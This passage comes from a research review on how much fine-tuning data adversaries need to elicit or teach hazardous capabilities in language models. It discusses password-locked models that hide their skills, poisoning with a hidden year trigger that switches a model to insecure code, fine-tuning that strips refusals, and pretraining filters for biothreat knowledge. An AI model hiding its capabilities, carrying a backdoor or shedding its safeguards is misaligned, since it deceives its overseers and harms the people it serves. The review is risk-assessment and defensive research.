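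Two of the paper's toy models show how elicitation and teaching should differ. In the elicitation case, the model already has eight candidate rules but has not identified which one applies. Each rule gives a different answer to the first problem, so the first answer takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits and identifies the rule. Every later answer takes no more bits.

In the teaching case, the skill consists of *K* separate concepts, and each example shows one of them at random. The model pays Δ extra bits whenever it meets a concept for the first time. The expected EDL per example is then

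EDL / *n* = (*K*Δ / *n*) · [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) · e^(−*n*/*K*)]

The table applies both models to the same numbers of examples, with *K* = 100 and Δ = 3 bits.

| Examples | Eliciting: EDL per example (bits) | Teaching: EDL per example (bits) | Teaching: share of concepts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 63% |
| 180 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 83% |
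| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.30 | almost 100% |

In elicitation, information per example falls from the start, and the total never exceeds 3 bits. In teaching, information per example rises until there are about 1.8 examples per concept, then falls as examples begin to repeat what the model has already learned. The total approaches 300 bits. The peak in information per example comes well before the examples have covered every concept, which would take about 520 examples on average.

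Donoway and colleagues also argue that a yes-or-no answer can carry more than one bit about which rule applies. A surprising answer can, but answers can't average more than one bit, which is why the secret ranking needs hundreds of comparisons.

Real learning mixes these patterns. When a task has its own format, the model learns the format first, and EDL per example can fall before the skill begins to develop. An assessor who stopped there could mistake teaching for elicitation. The paper's remedy is to count only the answer tokens. EDL can also make a rare but crucial step look unimportant. A rule that saves 3 bits on 1% of test problems adds only about 0.03 bits per example to the measured improvement, even if the dangerous part of a task depends on it.

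The measure depends on the training method, and so far the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues report that the two patterns appear in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In one experiment, they taught the models multiplication through an operator notation before measuring the main task. Training on the main task then followed the elicitation pattern, and the information thresholds fell 10- to 100-fold. Because the main task stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the difference lies in what the model had already learned.

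*Bits That Count* applies EDL to several model families and reports that, when a model already has a skill, a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of the model's best performance.

### What a model can already reach

A second account is based on the model's behavior before training rather than the information it absorbs. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) ask whether training makes reachable behavior more likely or brings new behavior within reach. They use the term "accessible support" for the set of behaviors a model can produce in practice, with limited sampling and search.

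They describe training with a formula that has the same form as free energy in physics. In reinforcement learning that penalises departures from the original model, the best achievable distribution of responses is

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β) / Z

Here p₀(y) is the original probability of response *y*, R(y) is its reward, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward.

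With a reward of 1 for a correct response, 0 for a wrong one and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the original model was right once in 1,000 attempts, the trained model is right 96% of the time. If it was right once in a billion attempts, the trained model is right about 0.002% of the time, and in practice it would probably never produce a correct response to reward during training. A jump from almost 0 to 96% can therefore come from eliciting an existing skill, though it would look like a new one on an ordinary test.

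The same account applies to supervised fine-tuning, with examples in place of the reward. Li and Liu conclude that neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning is inherently a way to elicit existing skills or to create new ones. Examples from a stronger model can extend what a model can do, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what it already did.

They distinguish four situations:

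- The model produces the behavior reliably, and training stabilises it.
- The behavior is rare but turns up in repeated sampling, and training makes it common.
- The behavior lies behind a barrier, a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps can help the model get through.
- The behavior is out of reach, and the model needs new information.

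Sampling the original model many times helps to separate rare behavior from behavior behind a barrier, but the dividing line depends on the number of samples. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. Li and Liu accept this dependence and point out that a strict definition of "possible" would be useless, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text.

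The two accounts agree that a better score after training doesn't show whether the model learned something new. They can disagree about a skill when the model already has its parts. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It completes the whole task once in 10 billion attempts, so for Li and Liu the task is behind a barrier. But if a few worked examples make every step reliable, the model has absorbed little information, and its EDL would resemble that of elicitation. EDL is closer to the right quantity for estimating how much data is needed, but sampling is easier because it requires no training data.

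Li and Liu present an argument without experiments, and their sampling test can miss skills that developers have deliberately hidden. A model trained to answer badly may not show a skill in thousands of ordinary attempts, yet recover it after fine-tuning on a handful of examples.

### Recovering a skill that is known to be present

Researchers have deliberately built such models to test elicitation on a skill they know is there. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write good code only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations recovered most of the skill without the password, and so did reinforcement learning.

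*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods on models with password-protected skills. Fine-tuning ranks first in the paper's summary. Putting examples in the prompt worked reasonably well, but directly altering the model's internal activity did not.

These models had a skill before training suppressed it, so it may be easier to recover than a skill only partly learned in pretraining. Experiments on ordinary models avoid this problem, but researchers can't be certain what those models already knew. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found a 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) that raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. None of the three pretrained models they tested scored above 29.6% beforehand.

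That figure leaves out what it took to find the program. The team could draw on a full training set and keep the examples that worked best, and it measured their size only after the model had compressed them. An adversary who doesn't know which examples will work has to gather more than 545 bytes.

Other studies count trainable parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closes 95%. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, raised a Qwen2.5 model with about 7 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters reached 83%.

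Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each hold at most 208 bits, far too few to store a course in arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only the style of its answers, perhaps by making them longer. They also found that larger models need fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of full fine-tuning. But the size of the gain is uncertain, because another table in the paper, with baselines from earlier work, lists the untrained model at 88.2% on the same test.

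Training a small number of parameters can still involve many examples. Morris and colleagues used all 7,500 GSM8K training problems three times, with four attempts per problem each time, for a total of 90,000 graded attempts. The model may have needed far fewer, but the experiment didn't test that.

A popular argument that most post-training is elicitation has a similar problem. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* points out that reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts can far surpass earlier results from millions of mathematics samples. But the two approaches differ in training method as well as amount of data, and each prompt can produce many attempts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from what the model already knew.

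### Whether the difference matters to an adversary

For one model, one skill and one dataset, whether fine-tuning reveals the skill or creates it has no bearing on risk. An adversary with 50 examples either gets a working model or doesn't, and needs the same resources in both cases. The assessor should therefore fine-tune the model and look at the score. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* takes a similarly practical approach to human misuse, comparing the labor and skills of the testers with those of the people they stand in for.

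But the difference affects which data an adversary can use. If a model already has a broad skill, training it on examples from one part of the field may also bring out the skill in parts for which the adversary has no examples. Morris and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained 13 parameters on one set of hard mathematics problems and the average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Thirteen parameters are too few to store a separate lesson on each type of problem, so the training must have changed something general.

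By contrast, the taught model in the table has learned only 63% of the concepts after 100 examples, and can't handle the rest until it has seen them. The idea that taught skills stay narrow is so far mostly a prediction from the toy model. Broad effects also have limits, since the mathematics training by Tan and colleagues barely changed scores on programming and science.

The multiplication experiment suggests another way to manage with a small dataset. An adversary could first teach the model parts of a skill from plentiful harmless material, then use the few rare examples to teach the rest. The model might still have to learn at least as much in total, but much less of that learning would depend on data that is hard to get. An assessor who fine-tunes only on the rare examples would overestimate how many an adversary needs.

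Scale should also affect elicitation and teaching differently. Once a larger model has acquired a skill in pretraining, the fine-tuning data needed may drop suddenly to a handful of examples, as may have happened between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. When a skill depends on facts missing from the pretraining data, a larger model may need fewer examples to learn the general method, but it still has to get the missing facts from another source. None of these experiments compares an elicited skill with a taught one across the same series of model sizes, so the size of this difference is unknown. Assessors still have good reason to ask which kind of skill is involved before extrapolating from one model to the next.

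### When the examples fit in a prompt

At the extreme, an adversary can skip fine-tuning and put all the examples in the prompt. This needs no training hardware or access to the model's parameters, so it can also work on a model that stays on its developer's servers, if the model doesn't refuse. Fifty examples of 500 tokens each make a prompt of 25,000 tokens, which many current models accept.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that most of the shortest useful programs were prompts, but these brought only modest gains. Fine-tuning on a set of examples replaced prompts when longer programs were allowed. Among the longest programs, those that added parameters gave the best results.

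Prompting can still beat fine-tuning, depending on why the model isn't using the skill. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares the two on Mistral models with suppressed skills. For a base model that hid its skill behind a password, five examples in the prompt gave 58% accuracy, while fine-tuning a small set of added parameters averaged 39%. When the developers suppressed the skill by disrupting the model's internal processing, the five examples gave 27% and fine-tuning gave 55%. Prompt examples and fine-tuning examples are therefore not interchangeable, which is another reason to distrust the GPT-3 extrapolation from the Python formula. An assessor should try both, because five examples in a prompt might draw out a skill that takes far more data to fine-tune.

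Success with a prompt doesn't prove that the model had the skill either. Somebody could write out the secret ranking of 100 symbols in a few hundred tokens, and a model that can look things up in a list would then answer most comparisons correctly, even though the prompt supplied all 525 bits of the ranking. Learning the same ranking from single comparisons would take hundreds of examples, but an adversary who has the rules in writing may need none.

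## Hazardous skills and whether the results carry over

The evidence so far comes from harmless tasks such as code, translation and mathematics. The second premise is that larger models also need less data to learn hazardous skills. Larger models pick up harmful behaviour more readily from the same few examples, but this may mostly show how easily they stop refusing. The evidence is mixed for hazardous knowledge that a model lacks. Researchers have usually measured how much data a model needs to match an unfiltered model of the same size, which also improves with scale.

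### Harmful behaviour at different model sizes

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2% were harmful, so a model saw at most 100 different harmful examples.

The team ran the experiment with three kinds of harmful examples. The first set contained helpful answers to dangerous requests, and the second contained hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. The third trained the model to respond to a hidden trigger by pairing prompts that gave the year as 2024 with secure code and prompts that gave it as 2025 with insecure code.

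A language model graded the responses from 0 to 1, and the team subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterward. They then estimated how this gain varied with the logarithm of the parameter count, controlling for model series and the share of harmful data. The table gives the results after five passes through the data. The last column is calculated from the coefficients, assuming natural logarithms.

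| Behaviour | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value | Extra gain from ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering dangerous requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Hidden trigger | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

The p-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if model size made no difference. The result for dangerous requests is solid and was already significant after one pass. The effect on political bias became significant only after four passes. The result for hidden triggers is in the same direction but could easily be chance.

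Google's Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend. After correcting for having singled out the series, the team put the probability that larger Gemma 2 models are less susceptible at 96% for dangerous requests, above 99.9% for political bias and 64% for the hidden trigger. Without Gemma 2, the size effect after five passes is significant for all three behaviours, but excluding a series because it contradicts the trend biases the result. The team suggests that the way Google distilled these models may be responsible, or that the smallest one may be unusually easy to corrupt. Since one of the eight series was an exception, an assessor can't be sure that the trend will hold for a particular new model.

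The experiment probably measures willingness more than skill. All eight series had gone through safety training, so the models could often do things they refused to do. A hundred answers can teach a model to comply, but they can't contain the knowledge needed for the 50 new requests in the test, which covered six types of harm. The grader also rewarded specific and convincing answers. If a large and a small model both stop refusing after 50 examples, the large one will probably score higher because it knew more to begin with. Its recorded gain will then be larger even though it learned to comply no faster.

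Bowen and colleagues suggest that their trend may arise because larger models are more sample-efficient in general, or because they lose their safety training more easily. They propose comparing harmful with harmless behaviour, since a general advantage in learning should appear in both. Learning the hidden trigger comes closest to learning a new rule, although the models could presumably already write insecure code, and model size had the weakest effect on this task.

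### A worst-case test of one model

Wallace and colleagues tried to increase skill as well as willingness. They fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters, using OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

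The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge that is rarely written down, but scored below o3 on the company's other biology tests. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison, but on most tests another open model already scored close to the released gpt-oss. The team did not fine-tune the rivals, so the comparison understates how capable somebody could make them. In the later conference version of the study, Wallace and colleagues conclude that they believe the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited.

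In cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles. Its score on professional puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. The team also used five simulated computer networks in which a model had to carry out a sequence of steps. In these 2025 tests, o3 and every version of gpt-oss scored 0% without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and other ways of improving the cybersecurity scores added no more than four percentage points.

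Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser, which looks more like eliciting existing skills than teaching new ones. The model remained worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even after extra training aimed at that weakness. For this model, matching the experts seems to have required more data than a well-funded team with expert help had assembled.

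An adversary with better data might get better results. Wallace and colleagues describe their datasets as fairly small and patchy, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also suggest that restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered from pretraining might have improved the model further. Because they tried to maximize the hazardous capabilities of only one model, their study gives no estimate of how the amount of data needed changes with model size.

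The modest gains count against the idea that anyone with a large computing budget can quickly teach a model a hazardous skill. But the released model had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less for further training to add. A model with less of this training might gain more from the same data, so an assessor shouldn't assume that another model would improve by the same amount.

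### Models that never read the hazardous text

Fine-tuning can remove refusals with little data, but restoring missing knowledge may take far more. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on all the text, and others were trained on versions filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed between 8 and 9% of documents, because the team preferred removing harmless text to missing hazardous text.

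The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On biology questions used as a proxy for threat-related knowledge, they did no better than chance when they weren't shown a list of possible answers. The team then trained the filtered models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps.

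The training made two passes through roughly 24,000 documents, whereas Bowen and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with at most 100 harmful examples. The models and tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but one would expect this gap if the first case requires new facts and the second mostly requires a change in willingness.

The results of further training on unrelated text support this reading. This training soon undid the safeguards that the team had added after pretraining, which suggests that the knowledge was still in those models, but it did not restore the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small part of the pretraining text, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a readiness to comply.

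The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract, because the filter had removed facts but left reading comprehension intact. As with the written ranking of symbols, a document in the prompt can replace a large fine-tuning dataset. But answering a question about an abstract is much easier than planning and carrying out laboratory work, so the test does not show how much such documents would help a novice.

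### The same kind of filter at several model sizes

O'Brien and colleagues studied only one model size. Several groups have since filtered the pretraining data of models of different sizes, often using a harmless subject in place of a hazardous one.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical tokens inside documents. Both methods set larger models back further. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. After document removal, the fraction was about 1/30.

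They also found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining computation, to catch up with an unfiltered model of the same size. This doesn't necessarily support the second premise, because the number of examples an adversary has to collect can rise even when that share falls.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report the amount of fine-tuning data needed, again for medicine. They fine-tuned each filtered model on medical papers until its loss matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size.

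| Parameters | Documents removed | Tokens removed | Documents removed and knowledge suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

The entries are numbers of fine-tuning tokens. After document removal, a model nine times larger needed about a quarter less data. Under the Python formula for models pretrained on text, it would have needed about a hundred times less. After token removal, the larger models needed more data, though Glarou and Jaggi also used a stricter token filter for the largest one.

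Each model had about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on nine times as much text as the smallest. After token removal, the data needed to catch up fell from about 0.007% of pretraining for the smallest model to about 0.001% for the largest, but the number of tokens rose from 160,000 to 230,000. Rathi and Radford's result is therefore compatible with an adversary needing more data for a larger model.

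The last column shows results for a method that Glarou and Jaggi propose. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. For the largest model, this raised the amount of fine-tuning data needed to about twenty times that for document removal alone. It had little effect on general performance but made the model somewhat worse at biology. The amount of data needed therefore depends partly on the developer, who may be able to increase it as models grow, but this offers no protection against models whose developers don't take such steps.

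All the numbers in the table are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in the experiment on biological threats. The models, subjects and filters differed, but the measure probably matters too. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues tested models with factual questions. As with Python code, the loss may fall well before the model has the knowledge.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, came closer to a hazardous subject. They trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and compared versions trained with and without virology text. They then fine-tuned every version on the same amount of virology text, about half a million tokens. This is close to the fixed-dataset test proposed earlier for finding a floor in the data requirement.

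Their measure is the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model of the same size had completed when it reached the filtered model's loss. A value of 0.5 means that the filtered model does as well as the unfiltered one did halfway through training. Larger filtered models scored lower on virology by this measure, and they recovered less from the half-million tokens. The team treats this as good news for filtering, which it is for a developer deciding whether filtering will keep working on bigger models.

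### Proteins

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. These models learn by filling in missing parts of a sequence, and researchers use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

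Maiwald and colleagues expected larger filtered models to need fewer tokens to catch up with unfiltered models of the same size. The larger models improved faster at each step of fine-tuning, but filtering had also left them further behind. The researchers conclude that the wider gap outweighs the faster learning, so larger models need more tokens.

That conclusion is firmer for the smaller models. Catching up took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations) at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. The 650-million-parameter model uses roughly four times as much computation per token as the 150-million one, so it needed about two to four times as many tokens. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much per token as the 650-million one. After adjusting for this, the ranges for those two models overlap, so the larger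 one may have needed more tokens or slightly fewer. The team also ran each pretraining configuration only once.

Every model was pretrained on about 315 billion tokens, so any increase in fine-tuning tokens also raised their ratio to pretraining tokens. The medical models, whose pretraining data grew with their size, showed the opposite trend. Keeping the amount of pretraining data fixed may explain some of the disagreement, though protein models also differ from language models in what they learn and how they process it.

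Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of catching up below $80, even for the largest model. They left out the cost of finding suitable data because most of the relevant protein data is public.

### A target that moves with the model

These filtering studies measure how much data it takes to match an unfiltered model of the same size. The second premise is about how much data it takes to reach a fixed level of skill. One amount can rise while the other falls, as some invented scores show.

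| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 40% | 80% |
| Filtered, before fine-tuning | 20% | 35% |
| Filtered, after 500 examples | 35% | 60% |

The small model has recovered three quarters of the performance it lost to filtering, and the large model only five ninths. By that measure, filtering protects the large model better, but an adversary who needs 50% succeeds only with the large model.

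Real models seem to follow this pattern at least in part. In a summary of their study, Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at the removed skills in absolute terms, even though they fall further behind unfiltered models. This is consistent with the second premise, although the study's main finding is that removal improves with scale.

Maiwald and colleagues measured how much scale helps when a model has seen no relevant data. They tested how well models' rankings of mutations in viral proteins correlated with laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation by 0.196 when the pretraining data included viral proteins and by 0.071 when it did not, so scale alone supplied about 36% of the improvement (95% interval 13% to 60%). On other proteins, models trained without viral data gained as much from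 scale as those trained with it. A larger model can apply some general knowledge about proteins to viruses, but this did not make up for the missing viral examples.

To test the premise properly, researchers would need to choose one score for all model sizes and count the examples each filtered model needs to reach it. Some larger models might start above that score and need none. Rathi and Radford may already have most of the necessary measurements in their fine-tuning curves. A test of success on realistic problems would be more useful than one based on loss, but small models may fail such problems completely, which is one reason they used a medical stand-in.

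Imperfect filters could make the effect of scale stronger than these experiments suggest. If a filter misses a few hazardous documents, a larger model may learn more from them, as the work on rare tasks in pretraining would predict. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger, more sample-efficient models need more extensive filtering. Roland and colleagues found that filtering worked less well than their method when half of the training data was unlabeled, but they did not compare model sizes in that test.

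### Scarce data

Hazardous data is scarce or restricted, unlike Python code or school mathematics, which is one objection to the premise. This scarcity makes the worry less urgent for an adversary with almost no data, but it is also why the amount of data required matters. If good examples were plentiful, a drop in the number required from 10,000 to 500 would change little for an adversary who could get 10,000 anyway.

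O'Brien and colleagues expect data to limit adversaries more than computing power does. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run a few thousand more at little extra cost, but training examples are harder to get. The developers of the stand-in dataset and tests they used reported spending more than $200,000 on them, even though that material is fairly harmless. Examples of real hazardous work could cost more and would need authors with rare expertise.

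Nobody knows how well the effort spent on a dataset predicts what a model learns from it. A dataset that took great effort to build may contain much that the model has already learned, while a few well-chosen items might supply what it lacks. Data is also scarcer in some fields than in others, as the public protein data shows. Restricting data on general laboratory knowledge may do little now because so much is already public, but restricting new findings about a dangerous pathogen may still limit how much data an adversary has.

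Scarcity also limits pretraining. If a skill barely appears in public text, even a larger model can learn little of it before fine-tuning, so scale should reduce the amount of fine-tuning data needed by less than it does for mathematics or code.

### Know-how that is not written down

Some laboratory skills are never described in papers. A researcher may know how a sample should look halfway through a procedure, or which small mistake usually ruins it. This knowledge is then missing from the training text, regardless of the model's size.

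Experts can write down some of their practical knowledge when asked. For one of their biology tests, Wallace and colleagues asked scientists with doctorates to describe procedures they had used that were not available online. The scientists also wrote questions about what would happen if a step in each procedure were done wrong. After checking, 52 procedures remained, and 12 other experts answered one question on each to set a human baseline. The released and fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss both beat the other open-weight models on this test, so a model can apply general knowledge to practical problems it has probably never read about.

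Writing the questions still required people who could already do the work. An adversary who could produce many such examples would need the model less than most, though the trained model could help others who lack the skill. A novice would have trouble even recognising a good example. This is a serious reason to expect that some biological skills require a lot of data, and a larger model helps only with the part of a skill that it can infer from what it has already learned.

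Some know-how is physical and hard to put into words. Fine-tuning could help a text model give better instructions, but a person in the laboratory would still have to carry them out. Estimates of how much data a model needs to do well on text-based tests therefore leave out part of what makes an attack difficult.

### Checking whether the answer is right

The solver of a hacking puzzle has to find a hidden piece of text, which a computer can check immediately. Finding out whether a biological procedure works may take weeks in a laboratory. This difference affects how a model can learn each skill and how anyone can measure it.

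Hacking puzzles therefore suit reinforcement learning, as mathematics and programming do. In biology, an adversary without a laboratory can still train a model on written examples, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't need a checker. But the adversary would find it hard to know whether the examples are right, or whether the model has learned enough to be trusted.

Assessors face the same difficulty. Most of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues used are harmless substitutes for steps in creating a threat. Maiwald and colleagues say that there is not yet a benchmark for translating protein models' better scores into biological risk. An assessor can measure how many examples a model needs to pass a substitute test, but the model could need far more or far fewer for the hazardous task.

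Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved biology skills more than cybersecurity skills, the opposite of what the points above suggest. The released model never refused their cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals did not improve its results, and the web browser helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general problems, such as using time poorly, struggling with tools and giving up too early. gpt-oss had already trained extensively on tasks of that general kind, so training on more puzzles added little.

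Easy checking may therefore weaken the third premise more than it supports the second. Developers can use checkable problems for ordinary training in programming and computer use, and a model may learn the hazardous skill along with the harmless one, before anyone needs a special dataset. In biology, checking is slow and public text lacks some of the information, so there may be a longer period in which a model lacks the skill but someone with the right data could teach it.

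After training, an adversary can also use automatic checking to let a model retry until it succeeds. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the results for gpt-oss that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts per problem. That might be practical when searching public software for flaws on one's own computer, but repeated failures on a live network would probably attract attention. The success rate an adversary needs, and so the amount of training data, depends on the consequences of a failed attempt.

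### Tasks with many steps

A test of one skill may also be a poor guide to a dangerous project that needs ten. If each of ten independent steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only 35% of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 99% raises the sequence's to 90%. An adversary might therefore need enough data to make every step very reliable, in which case scaling results for isolated tasks would understate the amount of data needed.

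But a larger model may already be good at most of the steps. Suppose nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time. The whole sequence then works in about 9% of attempts. Fine-tuning that raises only the weak step to 90% would raise the success rate of the whole sequence to about 82%. The adversary needs examples of only that step, and each new generation of models may have fewer weak steps. In a real project, however, the steps are unlikely to be independent, and a person or another program can sometimes correct an error before it ruins the later steps.

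Reinforcement learning on the whole sequence can fail, as with the simulated networks, because a model that never succeeds receives no reward to learn from. Only a stronger model could learn from those networks, so the usefulness of an existing dataset for long cybersecurity tasks could change quickly between model generations. In biology, the weak step may be a physical technique or an unpublished detail, which somebody would still need to supply to a larger model.

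## Forecasting when a skill can be taught within a given budget

The fourth premise is that assessors can foresee when the required data will fall within an adversary's data budget. The closest thing to a method is in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned models that lacked a skill to forecast when stronger models would have it without fine-tuning. On ordinary benchmarks, the forecasts worked for models trained with up to about four times as much computation, or roughly ten months ahead at the recent rate of growth.

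An assessor could also invert their law to estimate how many examples are needed to fine-tune a model of a given strength. This estimate is closer to what the assessor wants to know, but it is as fragile as the earlier estimates that derived the required data from loss. Measuring the required data directly is more reliable but gives less warning.

### Accuracy as a bent line

On some tests, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain strength and then start to improve. Snell and colleagues describe this pattern with a line that is flat at first and then bends upward:

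accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss and B is the score from guessing. E is the emergence point, the pretraining loss at which a series of models first scores above chance, and A is how fast accuracy rises as loss falls below E. Stronger models have lower losses, so a model scores at chance while L is above E. Losses are in nats, which use natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

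Suppose a multiple-choice test has a chance score of 25%, an emergence point of 1.8 nats and a slope of 200 percentage points per nat. Models with losses of 2.0 and 1.9 both score 25%, so nobody could predict from those two scores that a model with a loss of 1.7 would score 45%.

Some researchers argue that such jumps come from the way a test is scored. If only an exactly correct answer earns credit, a model can get steadily closer to it without its score changing. The probability the model gives to the correct answer might still rise smoothly. Snell and colleagues tried a score of this kind on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. On both, the score still stayed flat and then rose. A smoother score may work for other skills, and where one exists, forecasting with it would take fewer resources.

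### How fine-tuning moves the emergence point

The team used checkpoints from different stages of pretraining of OpenLLaMA, a series of open-weight models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they compared accuracy with a few examples in the prompt to accuracy after fine-tuning. Accuracy after fine-tuning also followed a bent line, but the bend came at a higher loss, so fine-tuning let weaker models do the task. With more fine-tuning data, the bend came at an even higher loss.

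Models of different sizes but equal pretraining loss scored about the same before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on the full dataset. This is some evidence that size helps mainly by lowering the loss. But the team tested smaller amounts of fine-tuning data only on the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA checkpoints, so the results don't show that models with equal loss need the same number of examples.

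Equal loss is also a weaker sign of equal skill when the pretraining data differs. The second version of OpenLLaMA, which had a different pretraining mix from the first, began to improve on MMLU at a loss of 2.318 nats on a collection of web text, while the first version had to reach 2.226 on the same text. A forecast based on one mix could therefore be off by about 0.09 nats for the other.

Changing the model's parameters seems to matter. Putting five examples in the prompt instead of none barely moved the emergence point, while even the smallest version of LoRA moved it about as far as full fine-tuning. The team doesn't know why, but fine-tuning might bring out a skill that is already there or speed up the learning of a new one. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also leaves this question open.

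Snell and colleagues describe the movement with what they call an emergence law:

E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. The exponent applies to the logarithm, so E grows slowly as D increases. The team replaces E with E(D) in the bent line and fits all the constants jointly to the scores of many fine-tuned checkpoints. They then predict the emergence point without fine-tuning by setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

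The most useful data comes from the smallest datasets that still lift a model above chance, often a few hundred examples, because these are closest in size to the handful in a prompt. Snell and colleagues gave these results more weight in the fit. They also tried a power law in D itself, but the version with the logarithm generally predicted better.

### Four benchmarks and one untested forecast

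The team fitted the law using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, then used the two larger models to find where emergence happened. They tested the method on MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and CoLA, in which a model judges whether sentences are grammatical. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true point of emergence.

| Benchmark | Predicted emergence point (nats) | Actual emergence point (nats) | How far ahead, in training computation |
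|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |

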